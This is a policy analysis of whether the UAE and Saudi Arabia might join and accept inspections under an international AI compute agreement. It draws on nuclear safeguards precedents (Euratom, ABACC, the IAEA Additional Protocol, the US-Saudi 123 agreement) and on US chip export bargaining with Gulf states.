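Argentina and Brazil had no supranational institution to build on. Both had developed uranium enrichment under military governments, outside international inspection, and each worried about what the other might do with it. Civilian presidents took office in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and began visiting each other's sensitive nuclear plants. In 1991 the two countries created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

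ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine facilities and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Most are specialists borrowed from national nuclear bodies for a visit, so ABACC needs only a small permanent staff. Each government appoints two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission. Under a further 1991 agreement with both countries and ABACC, the IAEA works with ABACC but must reach its own conclusions. ABACC has no court that could force a plant to admit inspectors. If one country commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the bilateral agreement and notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States.

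ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency shared by Argentina and Brazil, looks like a closer model for the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia and the UAE are rivals with expensive programs and no wish for a common government. A Saudi inspector would also have little reason to cover up for an Emirati company. But ABACC settled Argentina and Brazil's fear of each other, and there is no public sign that Saudi Arabia worries about AI training runs in the UAE. The governments that would need reassurance about Stargate UAE are those of the United States and China. Its secrets would belong largely to American companies, which would hardly welcome Saudi inspectors in addition to international ones.

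| Condition | Euratom | ABACC | Gulf states in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to force entry | Commission, backed by a court | None | None |
| Reason to check each other | A shared nuclear market and fear of a German bomb | Each suspected the other's enrichment work | No public sign of mutual fear over AI training |
| Inspectors | Permanent Commission staff | Mostly national specialists on loan | None known for AI data centers |
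| Technology | Members' own industries, with early American help | Mostly the two countries' own | Mostly American chips, with American operators at the largest site |
| Political basis | Common institutions since 1952 | Several years of rapprochement under civilian presidents | A thaw after an open rift |

The Gulf does meet one condition that helped Euratom: it has a common supplier with an interest in inspections. The United States supplied Euratom countries with reactors and fuel, and in 1958 it accepted Euratom's inspectors in place of its own. It could accept a Gulf inspectorate on similar terms, but China would have to accept it too.

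### How far the Gulf states act together

On October 18, 2026, the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, proposed that GCC states build a shared digital network and pool their computing resources, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia urges GCC to integrate digital networks, computing power* (2026). *From Crude to Compute* (Soliman, 2025), a report from the Middle East Institute in Washington, contains a more detailed plan. Soliman wants the six states to build national capacity first and join it together later, under a formal compact with the United States. He expects them to receive 5 to 10 percent of the world's new AI chips over the next decade. The venture capital firm General Catalyst's institute funded the report, and Soliman also advises clients on technology and energy at a consultancy, so both have an interest in the build-out. Building national capacity first would leave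 each state with its own contracts and habits of secrecy before any common inspectorate existed.

Recent Gulf history gives little reason to expect a bloc. In June 2017, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar and closed their borders, ports and airspace to it. Kuwait and Oman stayed out, and Kuwait mediated. One of the thirteen demands on Qatar was that it accept monthly compliance audits for a year, then quarterly ones, then a decade of annual monitoring. Qatar refused the demands as an attack on its sovereignty, and the blockade lasted until January 2021. A joint Gulf inspectorate would have struggled to get its Saudi and Emirati staff into Doha during that time, but Qatari gas kept flowing by pipeline to the UAE throughout. A shared compute network might survive a quarrel in the same way, because both sides would lose money by cutting it, but inspections lack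 that financial protection.

The next rupture was between Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the two largest AI investors. In December 2025, UAE-backed separatists in southern Yemen advanced close to the Saudi border, and Saudi Arabia bombed a UAE-linked weapons shipment at the port of Mukalla. The UAE said it had withdrawn its forces from Yemen, but tensions continued, according to The Straits Times' *UAE vice president visits Saudi Arabia in first visit since rift* (2026). In April 2026, the UAE announced that it would leave the Saudi-led oil cartel OPEC. According to Kamaeva's *Объединенные Арабские Эмираты объявили о выходе из ОПЕК* (2026), the UAE government felt that its Arab allies had failed to protect it from Iranian attacks.

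Relations have since improved. Azhari (2026) reported in *Saudi, UAE ministers use social media to signal unity* that senior media officials from both countries published similar messages of friendship at the same hour on July 21. On September 29, the Emirati vice president, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, met the Saudi crown prince in the first visit by a senior Emirati official since the rift. By October, the GCC's secretary-general, Jasem al-Budaiwi, was saying that the Gulf was more united than ever (Gulf Times, *The Gulf is more united than ever*, 2026). Promoting unity is part of al-Budaiwi's job, and matching posts take little effort. The visit is better evidence, but it shows only that the two governments are talking again.

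US export rules further divide the Gulf states. In late 2023 Washington effectively barred both Saudi Arabia and the UAE from receiving Nvidia's best chips, and it later eased the restrictions for both, as ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw* describes. The July 2026 rule then eased access further for the UAE alone. If the GCC joined as a bloc, Saudi Arabia would have good reason to demand the same treatment, and the UAE would have little reason to risk its lead by tying itself to five states with weaker terms. The members could also disagree over where to put a headquarters, as they did in 2009, when the UAE pulled out of the planned Gulf monetary union after the others chose Riyadh for its central institution.

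### What Gulf officials have said about limits

No Gulf government appears to have taken a public position on an international training cap, a compute inventory or inspections of AI data centers. The closest statements come from Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI, in an October 2026 interview with CNBC. According to Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء: الإمارات لن تضغط مكابح الذكاء الاصناعي* (2026), he said that the UAE does not call for slowing AI or asking companies to stop. He said people greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do, but accepted that there are risks. He also wanted governments to hold AI companies accountable, and pointed out that firms calling themselves "labs" are businesses seeking revenue.

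Less than a week later, Al Olama said that the major powers must reach a consensus on regulating AI in destructive systems (Christou, *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*, 2026). His remark concerned weapons and did not endorse limits on training. In July, he represented the Emirati president at the UN's global dialogue on AI governance, where his priority was access to technology and infrastructure, according to Combs in *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN* (2026).

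Saudi Arabia has joined calls for cooperation on AI ethics, including a joint statement with UNESCO in September, which Asharq Al-Awsat covered in *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). Joining such statements requires much less of a government than opening a data center to foreign inspectors.

Al Olama's remarks suggest that the UAE would resist a pause. An inventory might be easier to accept, particularly if it put most of the duties on American companies and protected access to chips. This is a guess based on a few statements, and neither government has had to respond to a concrete proposal.

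### What an extra party costs and brings

If an agreement requires a government's ratification, that government can keep it from taking effect. If each government had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, an agreement that needed only the United States and China would have about a 90 percent chance of taking effect. Requiring all six Gulf states to ratify as well would cut that to 66 percent. These figures are only an illustration, because real governments influence one another. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because some of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so.

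A new party need not get a veto, however. Scher and colleagues propose an executive council made up of the United States and China, which could later admit other powerful states. They want few governments to have a say in amendments so that the rules can change quickly. They expect the two powers to draw in nearly all other countries, with sanctions as a last resort. This solves the voting problem but makes membership less attractive. The UAE would have to accept rules that two other governments could rewrite, so it would probably ask for a seat on the council or something else of value.

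Access to advanced chips is the obvious incentive for Gulf states to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes barring states without internationally certified AI regulation from importing them. Such a rule would give the UAE a strong reason to join, but the UAE also has bargaining power. A state that hosts a gigawatt of American computers could delay joining until it gets the terms it wants. West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries did this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they ratified only in 1975, after securing Euratom's role in inspections.

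Each new party might also cheat or withdraw after learning how the inspections work. This is a weaker objection to admitting a state that already has the chips, since outside the agreement it could do what the agreement prohibits without breaking a commitment.

The UAE might also help the United States and China reach an agreement. It hosted American, Russian and Ukrainian delegations for talks in November 2026, according to Gulf News' *UAE President receives US delegation participating in trilateral talks*. ECFR says the Gulf states present themselves as a neutral AI hub, and notes that China's Alibaba Cloud opened a second data center in Dubai in October 2025. But Beijing might reasonably see the UAE as an American partner. Gulf News' *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit* reported that the UAE was in Washington in June 2026 to deepen its AI partnership with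 the United States at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains.

It is also unclear how much the United States and China need a go-between. In September they agreed to set up their own channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If they do want a go-between, it doesn't have to be a party to the agreement. Oman hosted the secret American-Iranian talks that helped lead to the 2015 nuclear deal and never became a party to it. However, Oman had no centrifuges at stake, whereas the UAE would be mediating over computers on its own territory.

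## What nuclear inspections in the UAE and Saudi Arabia suggest

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have both decided whether to let international inspectors into nuclear sites, but neither has had to make that decision about an AI data center. The UAE accepted the IAEA's widest standard inspection rights before it had a reactor. Saudi Arabia kept most inspections suspended until 2024 and still doesn't accept the widest rights. This history partly supports the forecast that the UAE would open Stargate UAE to inspectors and Saudi Arabia would keep them out of Humain's data centers. However, the UAE made its choice under conditions that mostly don't apply to AI campuses.

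### The ladder of nuclear access

Safeguards are the declarations, measurements and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. What inspectors may see in a country depends on which agreements its government has signed.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*. The state declares all its nuclear material and the design of every facility that handles it, and keeps accounts of what comes in and goes out. IAEA inspectors check these accounts against the material by counting and weighing fuel, taking samples, sealing containers and leaving cameras running between visits. On routine inspections, they can visit only agreed points in declared facilities. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection elsewhere if it finds a state's information inadequate, but it has rarely done so.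 In 1993 it asked to see two suspected waste sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty.

A state with very little nuclear material can adopt a *Small Quantities Protocol*, which holds most safeguards procedures "in abeyance", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). Under the original version, a state didn't have to report its initial stock of material, and inspectors couldn't visit to check that the stock was small. The IAEA's Board of Governors tightened the standard text in 2005, but the change applied to a state with the old version only once that state accepted it.

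The strictest level of safeguards is the *Additional Protocol*. The IAEA's board approved the model text in 1997, after Iraq had hidden weapons work from inspectors who regularly visited its declared facilities. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by a Washington group that favors strict safeguards, lists what the protocol adds. The state must report more of its research and imports. Inspectors may visit places that support a nuclear program but hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops. They can ask at short notice to enter any building on a nuclear site, and they can go to undeclared places to follow up an inconsistency. The state may protect trade secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. Adopting a protocol is voluntary,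 but 144 states have ratified one.

The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for AI chips.

| Rung | What the state declares | Where inspectors may go | Equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Quantities Protocol, original version | Very little | Almost nowhere | A promise that the country has too few chips to matter |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | All nuclear material and the facilities that handle it | Agreed points in declared facilities | Chip counts in declared data centers |
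| Additional Protocol | Also research, equipment manufacture, mines and some trade | Any building on a nuclear site, and undeclared places when questions arise | Also visits to warehouses, importers and unlisted buildings |

An AI inventory would need something like the top rung to deal with undeclared sites.

### The UAE: inspection rights before reactors

In April 2008, the UAE published a nuclear policy in which it gave up enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb, from used reactor fuel. A country that does neither has to buy its fuel abroad, but its reactors worry other governments much less.

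The UAE then turned this policy into a commitment to the United States. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act sets the conditions for major nuclear exports, and the resulting agreements are called "123 agreements". As the Congressional Research Service points out, Section 123 doesn't require a partner to give up enrichment or reprocessing, but the UAE gave up both in the agreement it signed in May 2009, which took effect that December. If the UAE acquires an enrichment or reprocessing plant, the United States may end the cooperation. Members of Congress later called these terms the "gold standard" and pressed for them in other agreements.

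The UAE also signed the Additional Protocol in 2009 and brought it into force in December 2010. By then it had ordered four reactors from a South Korean consortium for a site at Barakah, on the coast west of Abu Dhabi. The Korean design contained American technology, so the UAE needed US cooperation to buy it. Construction began in 2012, the first reactor started up in 2020, and the fourth entered commercial service in 2024. The IAEA therefore had its wider rights more than a year before construction began and almost a decade before the first reactor started up.

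The IAEA publishes its safeguards conclusions every year. For a state that has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, it can conclude that the declared material stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can eventually extend that conclusion to all nuclear material in the country, declared or not. The IAEA's board has never found the UAE in breach. But nobody has publicly accused the UAE of running a secret nuclear plant, so its willingness to open an undeclared building on short notice is largely untested.

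The UAE accepted these terms conditionally. In a document attached to the 2009 agreement, the United States promised that the UAE's terms would be at least as favorable as those of other Middle Eastern countries. The UAE can ask for talks on amending its agreement if another Middle Eastern country gets a better deal, as Saudi Arabia may soon do.

### Saudi Arabia: fifteen years on the lowest rung

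Saudi Arabia joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1988, but its comprehensive safeguards agreement dates only from 2009. Because the agreement came with a Small Quantities Protocol, the IAEA could do very little under it for the next fifteen years.

In a nonbinding 2008 memorandum with the United States, Saudi Arabia said it intended to buy nuclear fuel on the international market instead of enriching uranium. By 2019, its energy minister wanted "the full cycle", from producing uranium to enriching and using it. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia would have to obtain a nuclear weapon if Iran did. Officially, the kingdom maintains that its nuclear program is purely peaceful.

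An Argentine company built a research reactor in Saudi Arabia while the country's Small Quantities Protocol was still in place. Saudi Arabia rescinded the protocol in 2024, after the IAEA had repeatedly asked for a change. The reactor is complete but has no fuel, according to the Arms Control Association.

Saudi Arabia still has no Additional Protocol, which limits how inspectors can investigate rumors. Press reports in 2020 described a plant for processing uranium ore, built with Chinese help, and another possible undeclared site. Saudi Arabia denied the report about the ore plant. The Arms Control Association, a firm critic of Saudi policy, says there is no evidence that the kingdom has broken its treaty obligations. With an Additional Protocol, the IAEA could have asked to visit both places and perhaps ended the speculation.

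American governments tried for more than a decade to get Saudi Arabia to accept the protocol and give up enrichment in return for a 123 agreement. Those two conditions were an obstacle when the Obama administration sought an agreement in 2012 and when the first Trump administration did in 2018, and the second Trump administration dropped them.

### Where the US-Saudi agreement stands

The United States and Saudi Arabia have signed a 123 agreement, but it is not in force as of December 5, 2026. They completed negotiations in November 2025. They announced the signing, along with a separate safeguards agreement, on July 22, 2026, in the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). President Trump sent the texts to Congress on August 24.

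The 123 agreement takes effect after 90 days of continuous congressional session unless Congress passes a law to stop it. Longer recesses don't count, so a period that began in August can run into December. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution to block the agreement on October 15, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). On December 1, the senators expected a Senate vote late that week or early the next, but The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) called majorities in both chambers unlikely. No result appears to have been publicly reported yet. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on December 3, expected the agreement to come into force later in December.

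Even then, cooperation might not start soon. The IAEA's board must first approve the safeguards agreement. Trump has also said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, although the deal's text contains no such condition. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and could try to attach further restrictions.

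The safeguards agreement includes some powers from the Additional Protocol but limits them to "covered sites", where the two countries work together. Within 180 days, Saudi Arabia must give the IAEA a list of those sites and describe each building's contents and use. It must also submit a ten-year plan for its nuclear fuel activities and update all of this every year. Inspectors can enter a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there, and take environmental samples. Elsewhere in the kingdom, they have only their rights under the comprehensive agreement. If a visit to a covered site doesn't resolve a question, the two governments must consult the IAEA about what to do next. The Arms Control Association reads this to mean that inspectors could not insist on visiting an undeclared place.

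The agreement postpones the decision on enrichment. The two governments will spend two years on a joint study of enrichment and conversion, the step that turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. If both then agree in writing, enrichment may go ahead up to 5 percent uranium-235, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. After a further study, the limit could rise to 20 percent. Enriching uranium to that level takes most of the work needed to produce weapons-grade material.

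Experts disagree about how dangerous the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement is. Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, argues that the text is better than the press had reported. He points to the 5 percent limit, the inclusion of conversion in the study and an American role so central that it amounts to a veto over Saudi projects. The Arms Control Association thinks the agreement will raise the risk of a Saudi bomb and encourage other countries to ask for the same terms. Nephew also worries about cheating and precedent, so the two partly agree. But his reassurances mostly concern activities that the United States would take part in, while the Association worries most about a secret plant elsewhere, which the safeguards agreement does little to address. Two classified side letters may contain more terms, including on what Saudi Arabia may do if the study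 comes out against enrichment.

### Why consent was cheap for the UAE

When the UAE signed the Additional Protocol, it had no reactors, no enrichment plant and no nuclear scientists with secret projects to protect. Saudi Arabia was in much the same position in 2009 but did not sign. Inspections would have disrupted almost nothing in either country, but only the UAE had decided that it would never want to enrich uranium. Saudi Arabia wanted to keep that option, and an Additional Protocol would have exposed any later attempt to enrich in secret.

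Would an AI agreement ask the UAE to give up an option it values? That depends heavily on the limit. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body, released Falcon 180B in 2023, a model with 180 billion adjustable numbers (parameters), which it had trained on 3.5 trillion pieces of text (tokens). A common rule of thumb puts the compute at six operations per parameter per token:

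6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow a model trained with 26 times as much compute as Falcon 180B. The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would have banned Falcon 180B, which used almost four times that much. The nuclear record is therefore of little help in judging a low cap, which would stop Emirati researchers from doing what they already did three years ago. It is more relevant to an inventory of chips, which would not restrict anyone's research.

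The UAE also wanted something that it could get only from abroad. AI chips create a similar dependence, but that doesn't settle whether the UAE would accept inspections in exchange for them. The order of events is also less favorable this time. Inspection rights came before the Barakah reactors, whereas the companies behind Stargate UAE already have license-free access to American chips without any inspection agreement. The best remaining chance to secure inspection rights first may be the later 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE, whose chips have not yet arrived.

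The third difference is that the UAE knew what it was accepting. The Additional Protocol had a published text, dozens of other countries had signed it, and the IAEA had trained inspectors and laboratories. The agency also had agreed thresholds, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a state could make a bomb. No such agency exists for an AI agreement, and proposals differ on how much compute matters. The first phase of Stargate UAE would need about eight days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but less than two hours to reach 10²⁴. Depending on the threshold, a government that agreed to "inspections of large training runs" could be agreeing to an occasional visit or to constant monitoring.

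Even the nuclear notice periods would not work well for AI. Twenty-four hours' notice is tolerable in a nuclear inspection because radioactive material is hard to clean up. In 2003, Iran delayed access to a workshop in Tehran and renovated it before inspectors could take samples, but they still found particles of enriched uranium. A data center operator with a day's warning could stop a training run, delete the logs and be using the same chips to serve customers when the inspectors arrived. An AI agreement would need either much shorter notice or records that the operator could not alter.

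### Secrets that belong to someone else

Inspectors at the Barakah nuclear plant, which sells electricity, count fuel assemblies, and they can do so without learning much about the plant's customers or design. At Stargate UAE, the chips are a commercial product, and inspectors could probably count them without exposing anyone's data. But to check compliance with a training cap or a pause, inspectors would have to learn something about the computation, which may be what the operator most wants to hide. The UAE could open Barakah to inspectors on its own authority, but it has no authority to disclose the secrets of the American companies and customers at Stargate UAE.

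Enrichment plants are a better comparison because their owners closely guard the design of the centrifuges. In the early 1980s, six countries that had or were developing the technology worked out an inspection method with the IAEA and Euratom. A limited number of times a year, inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at unpredictable times and look for pipework that would allow a plant to make weapons-grade uranium, without seeing inside a centrifuge. Negotiators might find a similar compromise for data centers, but violations would be harder to spot because a change from inference to training happens in software, whereas an illicit change to the pipes is visible.

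An enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia would resemble an American-run AI campus even more closely. The Arms Control Association describes press reports that the United States might build and run the plant as a "black box", on Saudi land but with no Saudi access to the centrifuges. The Association warns that information might leak during the joint study or through the details that the Saudi nuclear regulator or the IAEA needed, and that Saudi Arabia could seize the plant if relations with Washington broke down. OpenAI would have similar worries about its models in Abu Dhabi. Nephew replies that the agreement bans the transfer of a legally defined class of nuclear secrets, so telling the Saudis how the enrichment process works would be illegal. A similar ban could be used to punish an American company for sharing model files with its host, but it would not protect files on a seized computer.

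The United States has agreed in principle to international inspectors at such a plant, which matters for AI verification. Any enrichment under the 123 agreement would have to take place at a covered site, open to the IAEA on 24 hours' notice. After accepting that, Washington would find it hard to argue that international inspectors can never enter Gulf facilities containing American technology. It could still reasonably argue that AI models are easier to copy than centrifuges. The plant has also not been built, and the study may recommend against it.

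War has given Gulf governments a reason for secrecy that the UAE did not have in 2009. The Congressional Research Service cites researchers who attributed more than 1,200 attacks on Saudi Arabia between February and May 2026 to Iran and groups it backs. An attacker could use an accurate inventory of AI data centers, with the location and contents of each building, to choose targets. States give the IAEA sensitive information in confidence, but a Gulf government would want strong guarantees before it told a new agency where its chips are.

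### What carries over to each country

The UAE's nuclear record suggests that the government will accept intrusive inspections if they bring it foreign technology and do not interfere with its plans. It would probably also want an AI agreement to let it ask for new terms if a neighbor gets a better deal, as its nuclear agreement does. If the Saudi agreement takes effect, the UAE may soon be able to use that right in its nuclear agreement. A request to drop the ban on enrichment would suggest that Emirati commitments last only as long as no other state in the region gets better terms. If the UAE keeps its current terms, its consent to an AI inventory would look more durable.

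The UAE's record on nuclear inspections does not show that it would accept a low cap on AI training or let inspectors examine the work of data center customers. Its officials have shown no interest in slowing AI, and nuclear inspections never required them to give inspectors access to other companies' files.

Saudi Arabia refused the Additional Protocol despite years of American pressure, yet it accepted short-notice inspections at places where it would receive American help. An AI agreement limited to named sites, such as an American-run campus at Neom or Riyadh, therefore looks more achievable than one that includes a right to search the country for hidden chips. Saudi negotiators have also learned that waiting can get them better terms. After more than a decade, the United States offered them an agreement without the two conditions they disliked most, and they may expect similar concessions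 from an American government that wants an AI agreement quickly.

The US government's own assessment of the nuclear agreement, which the Arms Control Association quotes, also found that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". Dual-use goods, which include advanced AI chips, have both civilian and military applications. Without such rules, even a cooperative Saudi government might struggle to say which chips had left the country.

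The reason for the Saudi refusal may not apply to AI. Saudi Arabia wants to keep its nuclear options open because of Iran, and there is no sign that it fears an Iranian AI model in the same way. Without that motive, it might accept chip inspectors as a routine part of doing business.

### Two countries in one field

This argument relies on two countries whose choices were not independent. They are in the same region, had the same main supplier, and took each other's choices into account. A skeptic could reasonably say that nobody can predict AI policy from these two cases.

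The wider nuclear record helps a little. Since 144 states have ratified an Additional Protocol, about three quarters of the UN's members, the Emirati decision was the normal one. It is therefore weak evidence that the UAE is unusually open to inspectors, while the Saudi refusal is stronger evidence of reluctance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government generally open to inspections has a 90 percent chance of accepting the protocol and a guarded one has a 60 percent chance. Someone who started with even odds on each type would put the UAE's chance of being open at 60 percent and Saudi Arabia's chance of being guarded at 80 percent:

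0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8

Neither number would justify planning an inspection system around it. Both are about attitudes to nuclear inspectors, so the figures for AI should be closer to even.

Both countries' membership in the Chemical Weapons Convention further weakens the Saudi forecast. Under the convention, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspected state can shield unrelated secrets but has no right to refuse. So Saudi Arabia has already accepted, at least on paper, the kind of access to undeclared places that it rejects for nuclear inspections. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so Saudi Arabia has not yet had to allow one.

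A trial would be more informative than either precedent. The United States could ask both governments to let a mixed team of foreign inspectors count the chips in one small, locally owned data center, without access to its data. A refusal would be a bad sign for any inventory. If they agreed, negotiators would at least have one precedent involving chips.

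## Using chip supply to bring Gulf states into an agreement

The UAE accepted nuclear inspectors when it needed American technology for its reactors. Today it needs American chips, so the United States could offer chips in exchange for inspections. No government appears to have publicly proposed this as part of an AI agreement. But the United States has repeatedly attached conditions to chips for the Gulf since 2023, and the results suggest what a supplier can get this way.

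### How the bargain would work

For the rest of Stargate UAE, the exchange might go like this:

1. The United States offers a set number of chips, plus repairs, spare parts and software updates.
2. Before anything ships, the UAE declares all its data centers above an agreed size and names their owners, operators and main users.
3. Inspectors count the chips already in the country and get the right to come back at short notice.
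4. The UAE makes it illegal to resell or move the chips without permission, and enforces the ban.
5. Each new shipment leaves only after the inspectors have confirmed the last one. If the UAE turns them away, deliveries and servicing stop.

The threat in the last step weakens as deliveries proceed. The later 800 megawatts would hold about 1.77 million H100-equivalents. If they came in eight equal shipments, the United States could withhold all 1.77 million at the start but only about 440,000 after the sixth shipment. By then the UAE would have 1.58 million, including the first phase.

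A cutoff would also weaken existing data centers only slowly. In a 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta's engineers counted 220 interruptions from faulty chips or chip memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost only about 9 percent of its chips in a year. Stargate UAE could therefore go without spare parts for three years and still have most of its compute, while a forbidden training run could finish in days. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the supplier regularly renews a digital license, which would let a cutoff take effect much sooner. Without such licenses, withholding chips can persuade a state to join an agreement or admit inspectors, but it can't stop a violation already under way.

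### Who can stop the supply

A handful of companies dominate each step of chip production, so a few governments hold most of the power to refuse.

| What the campus needs | Main suppliers | Effect of a cutoff on a campus that already has chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs, spare parts and software | Nvidia (United States) | No newer chips, fewer repairs, no updates |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | No newer chips |
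| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | No newer chips once stocks run out |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | Almost none for years, because existing factories keep running |
| Leading AI models | OpenAI and other American companies | Users lose the service at once, though the chips can run other models |

The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes ASML's machines as a bottleneck for the whole chip industry, so restricting them is a good way to hold back a rival chip industry, but it would put little pressure on Abu Dhabi. The United States has the most direct influence over the UAE, and its export rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. It can stop Nvidia's deliveries on its own, but it would need other suppliers, including China, to refuse as well to keep the UAE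 from buying elsewhere.

### What the United States has asked for since 2023

In October 2023, the US government extended its license requirement for advanced AI chips to a long list of countries, including all six Gulf states. Every large sale to these countries now needed US approval, so officials could ask for concessions in return, although the rule itself did not specify any.

G42 was the first Gulf company to meet this condition. It gave up its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances in what Microsoft called a binding agreement. But Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* points out that the Chinese stakes went to a new investment vehicle controlled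 by the UAE's national security adviser. He also controls G42, so he kept the investments even though the company had met the condition.

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, would have replaced case-by-case bargaining with a global system. Most countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, would have had a basic quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. Companies could have exceeded it if they met security standards and reported regularly to the US government. The first phase of Stargate UAE alone is five times the basic quota. The rule came closer to an inventory of chips than any other US measure so far, although only the US government would have seen the reports. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, just before most of it was due to take effect.

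The president then flew to the Gulf and agreed on an AI framework with the UAE. According to Lawfare, a preliminary agreement allowed the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies with data centers there. The UAE promised to make matching investments in data centers in the United States.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says the Commerce Department did not license 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain until November 2025, reportedly after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges. The licenses came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The figure was probably 35,000 for each company, since Just Security adds that the chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. Humain later planned to run 27,000 chips on 84 megawatts, or about 3.1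 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a 100-megawatt data center would hold roughly 32,000 chips.

Just Security also notes that the licenses came after the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. Whether or not the purchase influenced the licenses, it gives a later Congress or administration a reason to reopen the terms.

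The July 2026 rule replaced individual licenses with a list of approved recipients. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) linked the change to the May 2025 framework and said the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments. According to Just Security, the security conditions on the earlier shipments no longer apply to new ones.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has also tried to set common terms for a group of countries. Pax Silica, its partnership on AI supply chains, began in December 2025 with seven signatories and had 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington. The UAE and Qatar joined in January 2026.

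Pax Silica's founding declaration contains a mild version of the chip bargain. Azernews quotes it as saying that signatories will "endeavor to provide access" to the full range of AI technology for trusted partners, and that they want to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The rest is similarly soft, and many paragraphs in the copy on a Lithuanian government website begin with phrases such as "We believe" or "We support". In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports that critics call the group nonbinding, unfocused and centered on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed forum of its kind.

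On November 15, 2026, the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which the State Department has published. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the declaration seeks to protect sensitive technologies, such as components and manufacturing knowledge, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of national rules and propose five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

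The declaration is not legally binding. The signatories "affirm" that protecting these assets is "a shared endeavour", which is the language of a political statement, and the working groups are only proposals. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) also describes it as political cooperation without treaty obligations. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) adds that it leaves implementation and funding open. None of these accounts mentions chip counts, inspections or limits on training. Saudi Arabia, Taiwan (where TSMC is based) and the Netherlands (where ASML is based) did not sign.

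Parts of the declaration could even hinder verification. According to Times of Oman, it warns of the harm from "unauthorised exposure of data" in critical systems, and a host could cite that warning when refusing a foreign inspector. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that an earlier Pax Silica statement, from June 2026, commits nearly three dozen countries to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, a commitment that would be hard to reconcile with a training cap.

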